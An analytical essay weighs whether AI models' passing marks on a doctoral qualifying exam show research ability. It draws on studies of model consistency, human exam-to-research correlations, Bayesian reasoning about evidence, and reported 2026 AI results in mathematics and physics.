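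They also tested whether models were consistent. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later classified them. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier answers in about 32 per cent of cases, compared with about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, the top scorer on the Columbia exam. The reasoning models were generally much more consistent.

In another test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and marked their own answers. They also marked versions in which they had been told to plant a subtle mistake. In about 31 per cent of cases overall, and 33 per cent for o3-mini, the model marked its original answer wrong or the flawed version right.

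This procedure could overcount misunderstandings. If a model tries to plant a mistake but leaves the answer correct, and then correctly marks it as correct, the procedure counts this as a misunderstanding, although the model has failed to follow an instruction and may understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the result as a lower limit on how often models misunderstand concepts, since a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes, but the possible overcounting means it isn't quite one.

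### Newer models

All these results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates are probably much too high for the best models of late 2026. The data are public, so somebody could repeat the study on current models. Giving the same questions to students who can define the concepts would also be worthwhile.

Newer research on related questions suggests that the gap between knowing a definition and using it has shrunk but not disappeared. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) tested models on 500 pairs of logically identical puzzles about family relationships, with one version in ordinary words and the other in invented words with explicit definitions. A model that could fully use a definition should have done equally well on both. A small model, Qwen3.8-27B, did 35.6 percentage points worse with the invented words. The larger Qwen3.8-Max did only 5.4 points worse, and letting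 models reason more could narrow the gap substantially. People might also find invented words harder, so a gap of this size doesn't clearly distinguish the model from a person.

A less encouraging result comes from training existing models on new facts. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) compares the models' accuracy on direct questions about the facts with their accuracy on tasks that require using them. After a few rounds of training, the models could recite the facts almost perfectly, but for a long time they did poorly when they had to combine them in a chain of reasoning. Larger models also had a gap between the two accuracies, and it tended to grow with the number of facts. The models learned these facts late and from little text, whereas the newsvendor problem appears in many textbooks.

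There is also some evidence that models' concepts are organised differently from people's. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the kinds of properties that people and 21 models associate with words. For abstract words, the best models' answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, while people's answers correlated with one another's at about 0.92. This is a reason to doubt that models and people have the same set of possible misunderstandings. But different associations don't have to lead to wrong answers, since two experts can associate different things with "justice" and still apply the law in the same way.

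The recent test closest to exam questions used altered textbook problems in atmospheric science. Strong models sometimes applied the usual method even though it no longer worked. Students also make this mistake, and the test had no human comparison to show whether models make it more often.

### What a score shows without a shared ability

All these objections concern what an exam score shows beyond exam performance. They have little force against the narrower claim that a model will do well on more questions of the same kind.

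If a pocket calculator gets a random sample of sums right, that is good evidence that it will get other sums right, whether or not it has the same numerical ability as an accountant. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this reasoning for models. If a model gets 95 per cent on a random sample of questions from an exam, we should expect about 95 per cent on another random sample from the same source. That expectation holds even if the model solves the questions in a way that no student would, because it depends only on how the questions were chosen.

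This reply fully defends the exam claim, because a pass depends on the answers, not on whether the model has the same ability as a student who passes. The Columbia models' high marks still support that claim, whatever one thinks about potemkins.

The knowledge claim can still be tested by comparing answers directly, if it means only that a model answers set questions across the field as well as doctoral students do. But the questions then have to cover the field, because we can't assume that a model good at one skill is also good at the related skills a student would have. In the invented example, the model and the student scored equally on one exam and 40 points apart on the next. If the claim includes reading diagrams, for example, the test needs questions with diagrams.

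The reply doesn't support the stronger version of the knowledge claim, that the model understands the field as a student with the same score does. That may well be true of some models in some fields, but an exam score alone doesn't show it. One would need other evidence that the model can also use what it knows in unfamiliar ways, and that it makes mistakes for reasons similar to a student's.

Passing the exam doesn't by itself show that a model can do research, because research tasks differ from exam questions. When a department lets a student who passed begin a dissertation, it relies on a connection between exam skills and research skills that it has seen in earlier students. Someone would have to establish that connection separately for models, by checking whether those that do well on exams also do good research.

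## Whether exam success carries over to research

A department that lets students begin a dissertation because they passed an exam assumes that people who do well on exams also do well at research. Several studies have tested how well this assumption holds for students.

### Exam marks and research careers

Some of the best data come from economists studying their own students. In *What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?*, Athey, Katz and colleagues (2007) collected records on 1,029 people who entered five leading American economics departments in the 1990s. Some departments supplied marks from general exams, the economists' version of the qualifying exam, and others supplied first-year course marks. The researchers converted all the marks to percentile ranks within each department and year.

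Students who ranked 20 percentiles higher in both microeconomics and macroeconomics were 12 percentage points more likely to finish the PhD. Since 74 per cent finished overall, a gain that size would cut the dropout rate nearly in half. Part of the connection exists because students who fail have to leave. When Athey and colleagues looked only at students above the 30th percentile, who were unlikely to be forced out, the effect was about half as large.

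First jobs come closer to measuring research. The same 20-percentile increase in marks raised the chance of a job in a top-20 economics department by 9.5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 20 per cent. But marks and background together explained at most 12 per cent of the variation in where students got jobs. Students who had attended a top-15 university as undergraduates were about 12 points more likely to get a job in a top-20 department than otherwise similar students with the same marks. So even among people, the same mark can go with different job prospects in different groups.

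Nobody knows exactly why the marks predict jobs. The course material may be useful in research, early success may give students confidence and impress their professors, or ability and diligence may help with both exams and research. Some of these explanations wouldn't apply to language models, since doing well on an exam doesn't make a model try harder the next year.

A smaller study suggests that passing exams and completing a dissertation require different qualities. In *Survive Then Thrive*, Grove, Dutkowsky and Grodner (2007) examined the application files of 78 former economics PhD students at Syracuse University. Of these students, 49 passed the theory exam and 32 finished the degree, so about a third of those who passed left without a PhD from Syracuse.

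Scores on the GRE, a standardised test for applicants to American graduate schools, helped predict who passed. Among students who passed, individual GRE scores did not predict who finished. Students who mentioned a paper of their own in their application were more likely to finish, and Grove and colleagues take such a mention as a sign of interest in research. These results are shaky because the study had 78 students and more than a dozen possible predictors. When the researchers combined the predictors into broader factors, general ability still seemed to matter for finishing, as did motivation.

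There is much more data on the GRE than on qualifying exams. Its Subject Tests are the closest comparison, since they measure knowledge of a single field. Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations*, combined decades of studies and estimated how strongly Subject Test scores correlate with what students do later:

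| Later result | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Marks on comprehensive exams | 0.51 |
| First-year grades | 0.45 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.39 |
| Citations of the student's publications | 0.24 |
| Number of publications and conference papers | 0.21 |

Based on squared correlations, Subject Test scores account for about 26 per cent of the variation in later exam marks but only about 4 per cent of the variation in research output. The exam figure comes from just four studies in the social sciences. For research output, all the citation data and most of the publication data come from a single study published in 1966.

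Newer studies of the GRE as a whole have similar results. Feldon (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes*, puts the share at 2.25 per cent, averaged over all outcomes. Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2021), in *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA*, found that undergraduate grades predicted completion better than GRE scores did among 1,955 physics students. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* reports that scores and grades barely predicted how much students published, but recommendation letters did help predict it, which makes sense if the letter writers had watched the applicants do research.

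### Students who fail drop out of the data

These weak correlations could be misleading. Graduate schools mostly reject applicants with low scores, and departments don't let students who fail the qualifying exam start a dissertation, so nobody finds out how these people would have done at research. A test that is good at keeping out people who can't do research may still predict little among those who get in.

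Ma, Wood and colleagues (2018) report in *Admission predictors for success in a mathematics graduate program* that about half of the students in their maths department had scored within two points of the maximum on the quantitative part of the GRE, and three quarters within seven. The link between that score and finishing the PhD was only marginally significant, possibly because the scores hardly varied.

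In another study, men who left science PhD programmes had averaged 742 on the same part of the GRE under its old scale, while those who finished had averaged 723. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* points out that almost nobody in those programmes had a low score, so the comparison can't show how low scorers would do and isn't evidence that lower scores help.

Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what the correlations would have been among all applicants. Without corrections, the correlation with research output was 0.17 instead of 0.21. A better remedy is to admit people regardless of their scores. One programme at Vanderbilt University did so, and its students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, found no association between these scores and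 success. But the sample was only 28 students, according to *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*. With so few students, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed one of 0.21.

The equivalent for a qualifying exam would be to let students who fail continue their PhDs. Something like this occasionally happens. According to the handbook text quoted in *Breaking tradition*, Harvard's biostatistics programme can pass a student whose exam score is too low if their coursework and independent research are good enough. It would be useful to know how well those students later do in research, although they aren't typical of students who fail.

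Models are easier to study in this respect. A model that fails an exam can still attempt research tasks, so researchers can test the same models on both and compare the results.

### From the Columbia exam to simulation

The final part of the Columbia study tests this on a small scale. Kumar and colleagues took six problems from SimOpt, a public library of problems solved by simulation. Five models had to write programs that simulated a system, such as a warehouse, and searched for a good decision. The researchers asked each model five times and allowed every program the same number of simulation runs. This is a long way from original research, but it is closer than a written exam to the daily work of someone in operations research.

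Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best despite its lower exam marks, while o1 sometimes produced no numerical solution. GPT-4o, which didn't take the exam, failed on the simplest version of the newsvendor problem, for which textbooks give a formula.

The reversal is less certain than it sounds, because only four of the six problems separate the models. In one of the other two, every model correctly estimated two unknown quantities from data. In the other, about when a mine should produce and sell iron ore, the models simulated the mine so differently that their profits could not be compared. A person had to notice this, because every program ran and returned a number.

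o1 also beat Claude on one of the remaining four, the problem of matching chess players. The programs had to find the limit on the difference in ratings that made games as even as possible while keeping the average wait acceptable. Ratings run from 0 to 2,400, and most of the models searched all or nearly all of that range. o1 searched only up to 300. If each of its 1,000 runs had tried a different limit, it could have tried one every 0.3 points instead of every 2.4.

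To do that, the programmer needs a rough idea of where the answer lies before searching for it. Researchers use this judgement constantly, but exam questions that ask for a formula rarely require it. Four problems are too few to rank the models on this skill, but they show that a model could write excellent exam answers and still fail at basic applied work.

### Olympiad questions and research tasks

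OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) made a larger comparison of the same kind using FrontierScience, a new test with two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Former olympiad medallists and coaches wrote 100 short-answer questions, and scientists who had or were working towards PhDs wrote 60 research tasks. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe these tasks in *FrontierScience* as problems that might come up within a PhD researcher's project and take at least three to five hours. One task is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a large ring-shaped molecule affects its electrons, and how chemists can make the altered molecule.

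In December 2025, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 77 per cent on the olympiad questions and 25 per cent on the research tasks. With 60 tasks, a 95 per cent interval for the research score runs from about 16 to 37 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap.

Some of the gap may come from the marking, though. Olympiad answers are marked right or wrong, while research answers get up to ten points and need at least seven to count as a success. A model that earned six points on every research task would therefore score zero. GPT-5 marked both sets. Wang and colleagues also discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, which lowered both scores by an unknown amount. The 52-point gap is therefore a poor measure of the difference between exam ability and research ability, but it does show that a model could be very good at hard, self-contained questions and still fail most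 longer tasks.

These scores are a year old, which is a long time in this field. They also cover only part of research. OpenAI notes that the test doesn't measure how models come up with new hypotheses or work with real experiments. OpenAI considers the most important benchmark of an AI system's scientific ability to be "the novel discoveries it helps generate."

### How much a pass is worth as evidence

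Whether a pass is good evidence of research ability depends on how often candidates without that ability pass too. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If R means that a candidate can do research, then

$$\frac{P(R\mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not }R\mid \text{pass})}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid R)}{P(\text{pass}\mid \text{not }R)}$$

The odds that a candidate who passed can do research equal the odds before the exam multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of candidates with research ability divided by the pass rate of those without it. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and passing leaves the odds unchanged.

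Suppose 100 students and 100 models take an exam, and 60 in each group can do research. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Can do research | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, pass | 57 (95%) | 60 (100%) |
| Can't do research | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, pass | 12 (30%) | 36 (90%) |
| All who pass | 69 | 96 |
| Share of passes that can do research | 83% | 62.5% |

In the example, a pass raises the probability that a student can do research from 60 to 83 per cent, but for a model it raises it only from 60 to 62.5 per cent. The models did better on the exam than the students, but their passes are weak evidence of research ability because most of those that could not do research also passed. A fail would be more informative, since none of the four models that failed could do research.

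For students, real data can't fully replace the invented numbers, because we don't know how those who failed would have done in research. The Syracuse figures do allow a rough estimate if we treat finishing the PhD as a sign of research ability. There, 32 students passed the theory exam and finished, 17 passed and didn't finish, and 29 didn't pass. The likelihood ratio for a pass is about 2.7 if none of those 29 could have finished, and 1.6 if ten of them could have. So even for students, a pass may be only moderate evidence of research ability.

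The Columbia exam gives some idea of how often models without proven research ability pass. All three models that took it in early 2025 passed easily. Yet in September of that year, when newer models were already available, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow still thought that models mostly hadn't achieved significant original research. If only 30 per cent of such models could pass, the chance of all three passing would be under 3 per cent. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the models as independent, although two came from the same company and the researchers had picked strong ones. Still, the true pass rate looks much closer to 90 per cent than to 30.

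With proper setup, o1 might have been capable of some research, but that doesn't make the exam more useful. Models from early 2025 passed it, and today's far stronger models presumably would too, so passing doesn't distinguish between them. A higher pass mark wouldn't help much either, because o3-mini had already scored 95.75.

A pass distinguishes a language model from the many early ones that couldn't write a coherent proof. That would make it better evidence of research ability if the question were about all models since 2020, but people today are asking about newer models.

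### Two good studies that don't join up

The Columbia marks and the data from economics departments, even taken together, do not establish that o3-mini is a promising researcher. The marks show that o3-mini is very good at exam questions, and the economics data show that students with better marks tend to get better research jobs.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains what is wrong with such arguments. The principle is

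$$E(A)\ \text{and}\ E(B)\ \not\Rightarrow\ E(A\ \text{then}\ B)$$

Having enough evidence for each inference in an argument doesn't guarantee that there is enough evidence for the argument as a whole.

One possible reason is that the result of one step is not the starting point of the next. Reynolds recommends writing down, wherever two steps join, what the study evaluated, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome, and over what period. In the argument about o3-mini, one study ends with a model's answers to eight questions in 2025 and the other starts with the marks of economics students in the 1990s, so the two have almost nothing in common except the word "marks".

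Companies selling AI tools for legal research have made this mistake. They advertised the tools as free of made-up citations because the tools searched reliable databases, but the database was only one part of each product. When researchers tested the finished products, tools from two large companies gave answers with made-up or false content on more than 17 per cent of queries.

The steps can also meet and still fail to support the conclusion. Suppose two models each write 100 proofs, which mathematicians then check. These numbers are invented too:

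| | Model with high exam scores | Model with low exam scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs | 10 | 40 |
| Flawed proofs that the checkers catch | 5 | 38 |
| Flawed proofs that remain | 5 | 2 |

An average catch rate can hide a difference in how hard two models' mistakes are to spot. For example, one study could correctly report that the model with higher exam scores writes fewer flawed proofs, and another that checkers catch 43 out of 50 flawed proofs, or 86 per cent. If that rate applied equally to both models, one or two flawed proofs would remain from the high-scoring model and five or six from the other. But if the high-scoring model's mistakes are harder to spot, five could remain from that model and two from the other.

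Reynolds also describes a way around the problem, called replacement, in which researchers study the real task directly instead of extending an argument from a benchmark to it. Replacement doesn't make the benchmark a better test of the task, but it may make the benchmark unnecessary. Applied to the claim about research ability, replacement means judging models by the research they produce.

### Research by AI systems in 2026

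First Proof, a project by a group of leading mathematicians, gives AI systems problems from current mathematical research. Its second round, in June 2026, had ten problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the rules, which required publicly available models. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to mark the answers. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, as a journal would.

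ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the problems. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It used the same model, plus several others when that model got stuck. The scores are uncertain because a few proofs were borderline.

The systems were good at finding obscure results in the literature and at trying standard techniques for longer than a person would. In one case, a system carried out an approach that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious. The biologist Claus Wilke argues that a PhD requires tenacity above all, and this case is a fair example of tenacity. According to Howlett, the systems also produced a lot of rubbish, which people had to sort through.

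Results from the autumn are stronger. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right. Some of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

These calculations were well defined, so the model didn't have to decide what to calculate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to testing that decision, with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This comparison is demanding because the best attempt came from a pool of 24 experts.

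AI systems have produced research in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

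Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to solve a certain type of logic problem. Many other results had depended on the hypothesis. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers found simpler proofs within days. In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

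On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. An internal model found a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). The same day, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents that produced the proof, according to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026).

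People contributed something to all of this work, but how much they contributed varies:

| Work | What people contributed | How people or programs checked it |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second round | Ten research problems | Experts marked every answer |
| TheoPhysEval | Fifty defined calculations | Comparison with experts' answers, some of which needed correcting |
| TasteVal | Eight research tasks | Comparison with attempts by human experts |
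| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | The problems, mostly with a single prompt each | Proof code for about 45% of the papers |
| Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | No input while the model found the main algorithm | OpenAI's separate refutation has a computer-checked proof |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | A research system built around the model | A proof checker, and experts who worked through the proof |
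| Invariant subspace problem | Confirmation of the model's argument | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |
| Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, one case | Guidance from a mathematician | Computer checks of the main theorems |

The systems rarely had to find a problem worth solving. Test organisers supplied the questions, and mathematicians already knew the famous conjectures were important. A critic could say that choosing the problem is the hardest part of research, and that no result in the table shows an AI system doing it.

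Doctoral students often get help with their research too. In the course that replaced the qualifying exam at George Mason University, DelSole and Dirmeyer allow advisers to suggest topics, comment on drafts and help work out what went wrong, but not to write a student's code or text. By that standard, receiving a problem from somebody else doesn't disqualify a model. Pagano's part in the Cohen–Lenstra proof is harder to judge without knowing how many of the mathematical ideas were his.

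The research claim is therefore well supported in mathematics, at least for the systems that produced these results. A student who settled the invariant subspace problem could easily earn a PhD for it. The claim doesn't depend on how the model would do on a qualifying exam. It would almost certainly pass, but that wouldn't distinguish it from o3-mini, which also passed.

This support doesn't extend to every model with the same brand name. Several of the results came from unreleased models, and as Reynolds points out, a shared product name doesn't show that two systems behave alike. A proof by an unreleased Claude model in 2026 is therefore not evidence of whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do research when it passed the Columbia exam.

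The evidence doesn't cover every field. Proofs are unusually easy to check, and mathematicians don't need a laboratory. The physics result covers calculations with definite answers, and TasteVal covers experiments that run on a computer. A biologist may spend months on an experiment that fails, then have to work out whether the idea or the equipment was at fault.

None of this work directly tests research ability in operations research, the field of the Columbia study, but George Mason's course suggests how a department could. A model would spend a semester on a project, with no more help than an adviser may give a student. It would answer the faculty's questions for 75 minutes at a time, revise its plan and hand in a manuscript. Students earn an A only for work they could turn into a publishable paper within a few months, and at least one student meets this standard every year.
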